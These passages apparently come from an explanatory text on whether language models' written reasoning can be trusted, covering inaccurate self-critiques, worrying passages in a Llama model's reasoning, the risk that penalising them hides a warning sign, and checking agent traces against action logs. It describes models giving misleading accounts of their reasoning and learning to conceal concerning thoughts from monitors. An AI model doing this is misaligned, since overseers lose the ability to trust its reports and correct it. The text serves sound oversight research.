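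Written reasoning can be unreliable even without such pressure. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Large models also did about as well when they revised responses without writing a critique first. A critique was therefore an unreliable account of why a response had improved. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but the inaccuracy of the critiques weakens that argument.

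Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning. Their rewards depended on correct results and proper formatting, so the model had no direct incentive to hide such passages. Penalising them, as developers may be tempted to do, might have stopped the model from writing them without changing their cause, and the researchers would have lost a warning sign.

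One precaution is to hide the model's reasoning from the judge so that the judge can't reward or penalize it directly. However, rewards for results still change the weights that produce the reasoning.

The precaution offers less protection in filtered self-training, where the model learns to imitate the full text of every attempt that passes, including any misleading explanations.

Reviewers can check some claims in a trace against the log of the agent's actions. If a search agent writes that it confirmed the eagle's speed in a second source, the log should contain that source. An agent's explanation of why it chose one query over another is much harder to check, because the log records only the query and the explanation.
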